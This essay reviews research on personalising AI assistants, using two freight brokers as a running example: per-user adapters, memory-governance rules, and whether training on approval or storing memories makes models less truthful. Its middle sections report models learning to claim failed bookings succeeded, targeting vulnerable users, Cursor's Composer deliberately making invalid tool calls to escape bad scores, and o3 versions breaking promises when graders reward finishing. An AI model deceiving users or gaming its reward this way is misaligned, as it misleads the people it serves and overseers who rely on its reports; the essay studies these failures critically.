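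Some of what an assistant learns from one person is useful only for that person. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes adapters trained on individual people's film tags. Training on a person's own history raised the score by 12.7 points, compared with an adapter that had learned only the general task. Training on somebody else's history raised it by only 1.2 points, so most of the gain came from learning about that particular person. But personal adapters gained less than one point on sorting news articles and writing headlines. Pricing is probably closer to film tagging, because experienced brokers disagree about what a good quote is.

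### A folder for each user

In April 2026, three researchers at Microsoft AI published a design for learning about each user separately. *Separable Expert Architecture* describes two layers that all users share and a folder for each user.

The first shared layer is the base model, an ordinary language model whose weights stay frozen. The second is a set of four expert adapters, trained on material about computer security, programming, database queries and general instructions. Neither layer contains any user's data. A router, which is a small separate model, reads each request and decides how much each expert should count. The system then computes with

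W = W_base + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ + w₃B₃A₃ + w₄B₄A₄,

where each product BA is one expert's change to the base weights and the four proportions w add up to 1.

The user's folder takes up 2 to 5 megabytes and holds three things. One is the routing bias, a short list of numbers that shifts the router towards subjects the user often asks about. Suppose a freight version had only two experts, one for pricing and one for letters, and the router gave them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If A's bias added 0.2 to pricing, the weights would become 0.8 and 0.4, and the system would rescale them to 0.67 and 0.33 so that they add up to 1.

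The steering vectors change the style of the answers, and can make them shorter or more technical, for example. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers as it processes a request, and the software adds a fixed list to these at three of the layers. The personal adapter captures preferences that the other two miss. It is deliberately small, with a rank (the r in the earlier formula) of 4, compared with 32 for the experts.

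To remove a user, the software first runs without that user's folder and checks that its answers resemble those of a system with no personal data. It then overwrites the folder with zeros and logs the deletion, with no need for retraining.

The researchers tested the design on two models, with 3.8 billion and 8 billion weights, and four invented users: a security expert, a casual programmer, a data analyst and a general user. They measured contamination between users as any similarity in their answers beyond what the shared layers would explain. Contamination was 0.009 for the smaller model and 0.049 for the larger, compared with overall similarity of 0.27 and 0.35.

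The smaller model passed 82% of the deletion checks and the larger one 89%. In each check, the researchers compared how often words appeared in the two sets of answers, and allowed a difference of up to twice the normal variation between repeated answers. They attributed the failures to chance, which is credible because the shared weights never changed and the folder wasn't loaded. But if the failures are due to chance, the pass rate depends largely on the threshold. At 1.5 times the normal variation it falls to 51% and 60%, and at three times it rises to 97% and 99%. The design is a better reason to trust the deletion, since a file that the software doesn't load can't affect an answer.

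A test with four invented users cannot show that the design would keep two freight brokers' information separate. Each user had a different subject, which the researchers acknowledge is the easiest case. A and B quote for the same loads, so traces of one in the other's answers would be harder to notice. Nobody hid a secret like A's $2,200 in one user's folder and tried to extract it through another user's account. The researchers judged style by counting keywords, so they did not measure whether real people would prefer the personalised answers. A service with thousands of customers can also fail in ways that a test with four will not reveal, for example by attaching B's folder to A's request.

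A thief could also copy the folder and load it into a downloaded copy of the same base model. A provider would have to encrypt the folder and, when deleting it, also delete the backups and the logs from which someone could rebuild it. The researchers also suggest updating the shared experts with users' data under differential privacy. That would weaken the central claim, because some customer data would then affect shared weights, and the protection would be a mathematical limit instead of complete separation.

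### Rules between memory and weights

An adapter is a poor place to store a fact that may change tomorrow, such as a price. Abbas and colleagues distinguish fast learning, which puts recent facts and preferences into a memory store, from slow learning, which changes the model's weights. Only patterns that have proved stable may justify changing the weights, and developers should then test that the model has kept its old abilities. They also place a layer of rules between fast and slow learning, and other recent work suggests what those rules might be.

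The first rules concern what an assistant writes to its memory. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a gate that runs checks on every new memory before it is saved, including whether it came from a trusted source. Suppose a shipper emails A's assistant that A's manager has already agreed to $1,900. Without such a gate, the assistant could save this as a fact about A's prices. *Learning to Remember* (2026) adds that an agent may save a procedure as a lasting skill even though it worked for the wrong reason, and recommends linking memories to their sources and reviewing them periodically.

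Retrieval needs its own rules because memory software often selects the entries closest in meaning to the request. If a shipper asks for A's lowest price, that request is very close in meaning to A's most sensitive note. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore gives each entry a scope, such as one agent, one team or one customer's whole organisation, and the software may retrieve an entry only if the rules for its scope also allow it.

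Old entries cause trouble too. *MemArchitect* (2026) calls outdated facts that keep reaching the model "zombie memories". The simplest remedy is to delete every record after a set number of days. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this approach as predictable and easy to debug, but notes that it ignores context. Alternatively, developers can let the model decide what to discard or, at greater expense, train it to do so. For a trade secret, the fixed rule seems better because A can check that the provider followed it.

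Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, propose that each record carry the information needed to apply such rules. Their format has eight fields, which could look like this for A's lowest price:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | A would go down to $2,200 for this load from Chicago to Atlanta |
| Authority | An employee who sets A's prices allowed the assistant to use the figure |
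| Scope | Negotiating this load for A; no disclosure to shippers or other brokers |
| Changes | A new figure from A's staff replaces it; it expires when A books the load |
| Source | The employee's comment on the $2,400 quote |
| Trace | Every offer in which the assistant relied on the figure |
| Type | A limit for bargaining, not an instruction to offer $2,200 |
| Time | When the employee made the comment |

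If the employee had meant $2,300, A could use the trace to find which offers to recheck. Ding and colleagues also require that a scope never widen silently and that deletion reach every copy. A monthly summary of A's prices that included the $2,200 would therefore have to stay as restricted as the original record, and deleting the figure would mean removing it from both.

Ordinary memory stores fall well short of this. Ding and colleagues tested five in nine scripted situations, including a withdrawn permission and a request for deletion, and each store met between 3 and 7 of 15 duties. A program that applied the rules directly met all 15. The simplest stores could generally recall that a value had been deleted, but they failed at duties such as reporting which permission was current or flagging a conflict between two people's instructions. This was a small pilot with a modest model, so commercial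 products may do better.

The rules also suit notes better than adapters, because nobody can read an adapter to check the source or scope of a lesson. Customer A can compare the assistant's answers with and without its adapter, but this reveals only the lessons that affect the questions A tries.

### What separate learning costs

A single customer supplies little data, and small customers supply the least. In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how individuals would answer survey questions. On trust in science, a model with personal parameters predicted 79.4% of answers correctly, compared with 72.1% for an adapter trained on everyone's answers. With only a tenth of each person's data, the personal model's accuracy fell to 69.1%. A broker with few loads could get worse quotes from an adapter trained only on its own data than from one trained on pooled data.

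The film-tagging result has the same pattern. The gain was 12.7 points when every question was weighted equally, which gives people with many questions the most influence on the average. It was only 3.0 points when every person was weighted equally.

Small customers may do better with a memory store. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compared a memory store with a private low-rank adapter (LoRA) on sorting news articles. With 32 past articles from a user, the adapter scored 0.537 on a measure that gives rare and common categories equal weight, almost exactly the same as no personalisation. Looking up a relevant past article scored 0.588, although the adapter was slightly ahead on plain accuracy.

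Separate learning also costs the provider money, more for retraining than for storage. Sui and colleagues calculate that private adapters for 1,024 users take up 8.6 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. But every new base model needs a new set of adapters. Li and colleagues needed one or two minutes on a data-centre chip to train a person's parameters on 20 to 40 answers. At that speed, a thousand customers would take 17 to 33 hours, and brokers with thousands of quotes each would take far longer. The provider must also attach the right adapter to every request, though existing software can serve thousands of adapters from one base model.

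The most serious drawback is that a lesson which would protect everyone stays with one customer. Suppose a thief poses as a trucking company and drives off with one of A's loads. A's assistant learns to check a trucker's phone number against the official register. A week later, B's assistant gives the same thief another load because it hasn't learned to make that check.

### Sharing only general lessons

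A supporter of separate learning can reply that the provider should share lessons, but only general ones that someone has reviewed. The provider would then warn every broker about the thief without revealing A's lowest price.

Much of what private adapters learn does seem general. Sui and colleagues looked for common patterns in one group of users' adapters and found that 32 of them accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by size. They built a hybrid with a shared bank of 32 small adapters and eight trained numbers for each user. It beat fully private adapters on all 12 measures across six tasks and needed about 151 megabytes for 1,024 users.

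But the shared bank has to come from somebody's data. For film tagging, Sui and colleagues used data from 829 people to build the shared parts and tested the result on 100 others, so only those 100 kept their data out of the shared weights. A freight version would need brokers willing to contribute their data to the shared parts, perhaps for payment. It would also share patterns that no one had read, so it wouldn't provide the review promised in the reply.

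Review is more practical for lessons written as text, but it is unclear who should do it. The provider could find out which lessons recur across customers, but only by reading A's notes, and it benefits when more is shared. A knows what is secret but has little reason to spend staff time helping B. An outside reviewer would have no stake in either business but would hold every broker's secrets in one place.

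A language model could do some of the reviewing. *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for testing memory systems, lets operators enforce memory rules with fixed tests, a model that reads a written policy, or both. But a person or a model could mistake A's know-how for common sense. "Add $150 for these warehouses" looks like ordinary advice to anyone who doesn't know that A took ten years to work out which warehouses keep trucks waiting.

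Requiring two approvals would reduce that risk. Nothing would leave A's store until A had approved the exact wording, and the provider would then check that the lesson was true and useful for other brokers. A would probably approve the warning about the thief, since it loses nothing by sharing it, and refuse to release the warehouse list. But A's staff would have another queue to review, and at a small brokerage a fraud warning could wait weeks for approval.

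## Whether training on customer approval teaches dishonesty

A provider needs some sign of which answers were good, whether it puts what it learns into shared weights or into an adapter for one customer. The easiest sign to collect is approval, such as a thumbs-up or a quote that broker A's staff send out unedited. If the provider trains on approval, an answer's truth affects the training only through the customer's reaction.

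Training on customer approval works most of the time, because people dislike wrong answers. But customers may approve of a false answer when they can't see the error or would rather not hear about it. Suppose A's assistant tries to book a truck and the carrier's system returns an error. If the assistant reports the failure, A's employee approves of the answer 20% of the time. If it claims to have booked the truck, she approves 90% of the time, unless she discovers the lie before rating the answer, in which case she never approves. If d is the probability that she discovers it in time, she approves of the lie with probability 0.9 × (1 − d). That is more than 0.2 whenever d is below about 78%, so she would have to catch almost four in five lies in time for honesty to earn more approval.

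Training can also magnify a mild preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fit a reward function to people's choices between answers and then train the model to raise that reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. At the optimum,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β),

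where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose people prefer an answer that endorses a user's false belief to one that corrects it 62% of the time. In the usual statistical model of such choices, the endorsing answer's reward is then 0.5 higher. If these are the only two answers, the model endorsed the belief 10% of the time before training, and β is 0.25, the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The trained model endorses the belief 45% of the time.

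How much people prefer agreement depends on who they are and what they ask about. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between AI answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, users preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%, and the rest were ties. Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap grew from 9 points to 23. In a collection of judgements from five countries, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answers to such claims.

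So people don't always reward flattery. But a provider that learns from its customers gets its ratings from people with a stake in the answer, who are more like Chatbot Arena users than paid annotators.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model can win some approval dishonestly. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training, and put it in four settings.

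| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To hide the failure |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure about trying something harmful, and gives higher ratings after enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
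| Political questions | Reveals an opinion in the question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In each round of training, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which also supplied their reactions. The researchers treated the best-received conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-received as thumbs-down, trained the model on these ratings and started the next round with the updated model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although nobody had told the model to lie. The model only had to produce a slightly dishonest answer by chance for training to reinforce the dishonesty.

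In the booking setting, users tended to react badly when the model mentioned an error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead questioned the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or ignored the error and asked for more details.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

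Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of conversations are with the targeted group and the model does harm in half of those, 1% of all conversations are harmful. A reviewer who reads 100 conversations at random has a 37% chance of finding no harmful ones. She would have to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and she would also have to recognise the harm. Average approval would mislead her, because if dishonesty raised approval in the harmful conversations from 20% to 90%, overall approval would rise by 0.7 percentage points and the new version would look better.

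Standard tests did not help much either. When Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the scores often barely differed from the original model's. The model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference.

They also tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' benchmark scores, so a provider could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

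The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming false bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

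The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted lies, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad behaviour, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. But they argue that the problem can arise even if only a few of a provider's users are exploitable, and that nobody can see some errors, like the failed booking. They found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on feedback from human evaluators learned to mislead those evaluators on factual and coding questions.

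Separate learning would not solve this problem. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to get worse if each user has a personal adapter, because training could fit one person's weaknesses more closely. A separate adapter might keep A's lowest price from broker B and still learn to tell A's staff what they like to hear.

### Approval in released products

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

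OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update based on the users' response. It completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use, including user feedback, had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

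Approval therefore failed both as a training signal and as a test of the result. But the incident doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta isolated the effect of an approval signal, the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they trained a model on a million examples to predict which ones would. They then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts (none, small or larger) and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

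The small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger weight by 28%. But the chatbots' helpfulness scores, from a separate model trained on expert judgements, fell by about 4% and 16%. The chatbots became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also learned to say goodbye, because users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. With the larger weight, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said it repeatedly while the user was still typing.

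Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. Training a model hard on such a signal is unlikely to make it more truthful, though they didn't measure whether the chatbots said more false things.

Cursor's coding model Composer, which trains on live use, found a way to avoid bad scores. Composer has to call tools for actions such as reading a file or running a command, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to deliberately make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, so that the failure never counted. Cursor fixed this by scoring invalid calls as failures.

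Composer's second, subtler trick was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. It learned this because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. A good programmer also asks when a request is unclear, but Cursor's reward didn't penalize excessive questions, and without a correction Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed through its monitoring and changed the reward.

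Composer gave users no false information about the code in either case. But a user who receives a clarifying question assumes that answering it will help with the task, and may spend time on an answer when the question mainly protects a score.

### Pleasing the grader

A model can score well because it does what its users want, or because it has worked out what the grader (the system that scores its answers) rewards. When the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell from the model's answers which reason applies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems.

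The researchers took versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by using a certain tool, and required them to promise a supervisor not to use it.

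| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would score well, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A provider that tested it only under a grader that rewarded honesty would have seen an improvement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, gives a simpler example. When asked for a random odd number, a late version answered 4 because a stray line of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers.

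The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. They measured how far its coding style shifted toward the grader's supposed preference when users or developers wanted something else. The average shift was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

These graders were automated systems rather than customers, and the o3 versions were never released in that form. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. But their results suggest a problem with fixing a reward each time a model exploits it, as Cursor does. Penalising a bad behaviour may only teach the model what the grader now checks. Cursor's account doesn't show whether Composer stopped making broken calls because it became more willing to attempt hard tasks or because broken calls were no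 longer rewarded.

### Which errors real users expose

Jackson and colleagues have a good reply to worries about reward hacking. They argue that in a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the simulation exposes the cheating. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true, but the dispute is about whether the reward does capture what users want.

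Jackson and colleagues' own episodes offer only limited support. Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. They don't say how the company discovered the broken calls, and they give no example of a user's complaint exposing a hack.

Better support comes from Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model. On prompts from user traffic, a reward model trained to predict preferences scored the twelfth version's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. But in a week-long test with real users, a measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%. The new version had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. It also relies mainly on trained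 annotators for its rewards, because it finds signals from users noisy. However, the test revealed a drop in engagement, and a dishonest chat character could be very engaging, so a test like this might not detect it.

Users also notice faults that AI models miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), models revised answers that users had complained about in real conversations, with and without seeing the complaint. A large model resolved 89% of the issues when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. A small model resolved 53% and 26%. In cases where only the revision based on the complaint resolved the issue, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time when the large model had written both revisions, and 54% of the time when the small model had.

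That is a strong argument against replacing customers' reactions with an AI judge. But in the real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted an issue as resolved if the revision addressed the complaint, so a model that gave in to a mistaken user would also pass. In a second test, they planted errors in good answers and supplied accurate complaints, and the large model's success rose from 86% to 96%. Complaints clearly help when the customer is right, but customers can't complain about errors they haven't noticed.

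Users' ratings of Anthropic's Claude suggest which errors they don't notice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated conversations for cases in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for the user or take over personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They also did so more often than average when the conversation showed that they had actually adopted a false belief. They did so much less often than average when they had acted on Claude's advice or judgement against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it.

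The contrast fits the mechanism well, because people who regret a message know that something went wrong, while people with a new false belief usually don't. But the method partly produces the contrast, since the researchers often used expressions of regret to decide who belonged in the message group. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

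People can miss dishonesty even when they have an honest system to compare it with. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Only 7 of 24 noticed a difference and could describe it in terms related to sycophancy. One participant, who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot, blamed their own questions. But participants felt they improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot, so asking users about their progress might reveal more than a thumbs-up rating.

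For A's assistant, the results could look like this:

| What the assistant does | What A's employee notices | Effect of training on her approval |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the fuel surcharge out of a quote | A total that is too low | Corrects the error |
| Claims to have booked a truck after the booking failed | Nothing until the truck doesn't arrive | Rewards the lie, if she rates the answer first |
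| Agrees that her unrealistic quote will win the load | Welcome support for her plan | Rewards agreement |
| Tells a shipper, falsely, that no cheaper truck is available | A better profit for A | Rewards a lie to someone who gives no rating |

Cursor's reply therefore holds for errors that customers notice, dislike and can trace to the assistant before the provider calculates the score. Programming has many such errors, because code that doesn't run is hard to overlook. But a programmer may keep a slightly wrong edit because fixing it isn't worth the time, and a security flaw may stay hidden for months.

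A provider can catch some hidden errors by waiting to score the assistant's work. If it scored a booking only after the truck had arrived, the false claim would earn the worst score. But the assistant would learn more slowly, and a provider that releases a new version every five hours would be training on reactions to versions it had already replaced. The provider could also check the claim against the carrier's booking record, which doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

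Neither remedy works for the unrealistic quote if A never learns why it lost the load. An AI judge could penalise needless agreement, but badly written scoring rules can encourage it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges whose rules emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the rules played those values down. They had deliberately picked values likely to cause this, so the result doesn't estimate what an ordinary judge would do.

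### A trial with real customers

Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials and for training that takes account of long-term outcomes. Meta's experiment with hearts came close to the right design, but it measured popularity and helpfulness. A decisive trial would measure truthfulness, counting the errors customers can see separately from those they can't.

A provider could randomly assign consenting freight brokers to one of four versions of the same assistant. One version would receive no further training. The other three would train for several rounds, one on simulated users, one on real customers' immediate approval, and one on real customers' approval after the outcome was known. Independent checkers, who didn't know which version they were judging, would compare what each assistant said with the booking records.

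Suppose the untrained version falsely reported success after 1% of failed bookings, and the provider wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. It would need about 2,300 failed bookings under each version. If one booking in 50 fails, that is about 115,000 bookings per version, and somewhat more because bookings by the same broker resemble one another. The provider would need fewer bookings if it planted harmless test failures, with the brokers' advance agreement.

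The trial would also have to look for targeting. If 2% of the staff rarely checked the assistant's work, only about 46 of the 2,300 failures would involve them, too few to reveal a small difference. The provider would need to recruit more of them and report their results separately.

If training on immediate approval reduced missing surcharges but increased false reports of bookings, the AI would be learning honesty from customers' reactions only where customers could check. If the training reduced both, including among the staff who rarely checked, Cursor's claim would also hold for errors its users can't see.

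## Whether remembering a customer makes a system less truthful

Broker A's assistant could become less truthful even if nobody trained it on approval. Suppose its weights never change, but its memory store holds a note that A's owner expects refrigerated rates to Atlanta to fall in the spring. An employee who has never heard this view asks whether rates are falling. The software copies the note into the context because it matches the question, and the model may then lean towards yes. Separate learning keeps A's information apart from other customers', but it doesn't remove this risk because the model still reads A's own notes.

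### Adding a profile or a history

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for an invented person and designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

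Another person's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points. So neither the extra text nor the mere presence of a profile was the cause. Personal conversations without a profile raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the conversations were someone else's.

A short profile placed right beside the request had the largest effect, and the effect shrank when other text separated them. The profile added 3.87 points when the text in between was 32,000 tokens of technical conversation, and only 1.82 when it was 32,000 tokens of the person's own conversations. Models may give less weight to distant text, or the person's conversations may already reveal most of what the profile contains.

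Those people were invented, but for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 queries each to GPT 4.1 Mini. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

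| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with a student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

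GPT 5.1 excused the person in 41% of its answers without any context about the user, and adding that context didn't make it significantly more flattering. For three of the other models, a memory profile increased flattery far more than the full conversations it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile.

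The Llama figures deserve less trust, because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of students' conversations that made the model produce gibberish. Unrelated, artificial conversations also raised the rate for three models, by 5 to 15 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead found a small fall after technical conversations, so the effect of long contexts seems to depend on the model and the task.

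Jain and colleagues also asked the students how well explanations of political issues matched their own views. Giving the model a student's history made no significant difference by itself. The match improved, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model could infer the student's politics accurately. An explanation can match its reader's politics and still be true, so this result is more about slant than falsehood.

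### Tests built to provoke failure

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much higher failure rates. It gave 18 models sets of about ten invented memories, each set followed by a question. In 200 cases, the memories included a relevant belief or self-description, but the question called for a neutral answer. The median model deferred to the memories in 97.8% of these cases. The best, GPT-5.2, did so in 59%, and three models did so in every case. Another 200 cases tested whether models would bring in irrelevant memories, and the median model did so in 53% of them.

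The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the cases are not a random sample of conversations. They also had each model answer three times and counted a failure if any answer was bad. GPT-5.2's 59% could therefore reflect a failure rate as low as 26% for a single answer, because 1 − (1 − 0.26)³ is about 0.59.

In a control experiment, five models answered the same 200 questions with memory switched off, and about 30% of the cases still counted as failures. Some of the deference was therefore ordinary agreeableness. The AI judge still had access to the memories, so it may also have counted chance matches with the user's belief as deference. In a second control, the researchers swapped in memories from other cases for a sample of 50 cases, and failure rates fell from between 59% and 100% to between 6% and 42%. Most of the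 failures therefore depended on what the memories contained.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared models with memory off and with four kinds of memory system, using 1,700 questions based on long dialogues. Turning memory on lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. However, more than three-quarters of the questions test for irrelevant personal details or repetitive answers, which may annoy a customer but aren't false.

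The remaining questions bear more directly on truthfulness. When a question contained a factual error related to the user's profile, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting it with memory off, but only 38 to 44 with memory on. Hu and colleagues also asked about past events that were not in the user's history, as if A's employee told the assistant to use "the Dallas minimum I gave you last week" when nobody had given it one. GPT-4o-mini's score for rejecting such false memories fell from 68 with memory off to between 22 and 27 with it on. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 14 to 17 with memory on and only 26 with it off, which suggests that some models often claim to remember things even when they have no memory at all.

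Part of the problem was that the memory systems almost always returned entries, even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. The models also gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question.

### A five-day trial with people

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on people instead of scoring answers. The Google DeepMind researchers had 992 participants talk to an AI model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each participant to a model with no personal information, one with summaries of the previous days' conversations, or one with a summary of an intake survey.

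Most comparisons showed no significant effect of personalisation. Participants came to feel closer to the model over the five days and to find it more useful and competent, but this happened in all three groups. Personalisation didn't significantly change how much people thought they had revealed, how much they regretted sharing it or how creepy they found the model.

After the last session, participants judged an AI's suggestions for unusual ways to use a household object, including some impossible ones. On average, the memory group accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation, and the survey group accepted 0.17 more. Neither difference was statistically significant. For the memory group, the margin of error runs from about 0.3 fewer to 0.5 more, so the trial rules out a large effect on this task but not a small one.

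After the first day, both personalised groups were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less willing than the control group to follow the model's advice. The memory group's model had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may explain that group's reluctance. The survey group caught up with the control group over the following days. Both personalised groups also ended the study less inclined than the control group to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable.

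The number of personal details in the memory group's messages grew faster, although its members didn't report revealing more. They also accepted more of the plausible suggestions in the final task. The researchers didn't correct these two results for the number of comparisons they made, so either could be due to chance. Afterwards, survey participants were more comfortable than the control group about asking human experts for advice. The way a system personalises its answers may therefore matter as much as whether it personalises them.

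### Why tests and trials can disagree

The trial can't show whether memory makes answers less truthful, because Akbulut and colleagues measured what people felt and did, not truthfulness or sycophancy. A person can receive a more flattering answer without feeling closer to the model. Truthfulness is also hard to measure in advice about a friendship, which seldom has a correct answer to compare it with.

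The two kinds of study also sample different questions. Suppose one in 50 questions from A's staff touches on a mistaken belief stored in memory, and the note raises the assistant's error rate on those questions from 10% to 50%. A test of only those questions would show a rise of 40 percentage points. Across all the staff's questions, the rise would be 0.8 points. The staff would probably never notice that rise, even if one of the errors spoiled their largest contract.

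Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens in use. Real memories may be sparse or irrelevant, and a commercial system may select them better than an experimenter's prompt does. But five days may be too short for a customer's mistaken beliefs to build up in a system's memory.

Google DeepMind could narrow this gap in the evidence with data it already has. The 992 participants produced 4,960 conversations, and independent graders who didn't know which group each participant was in could count how often each model endorsed something it should have questioned. A follow-up trial could ask questions with known answers, including some answers that contradict what participants said earlier.

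### False memories, mistaken or planted

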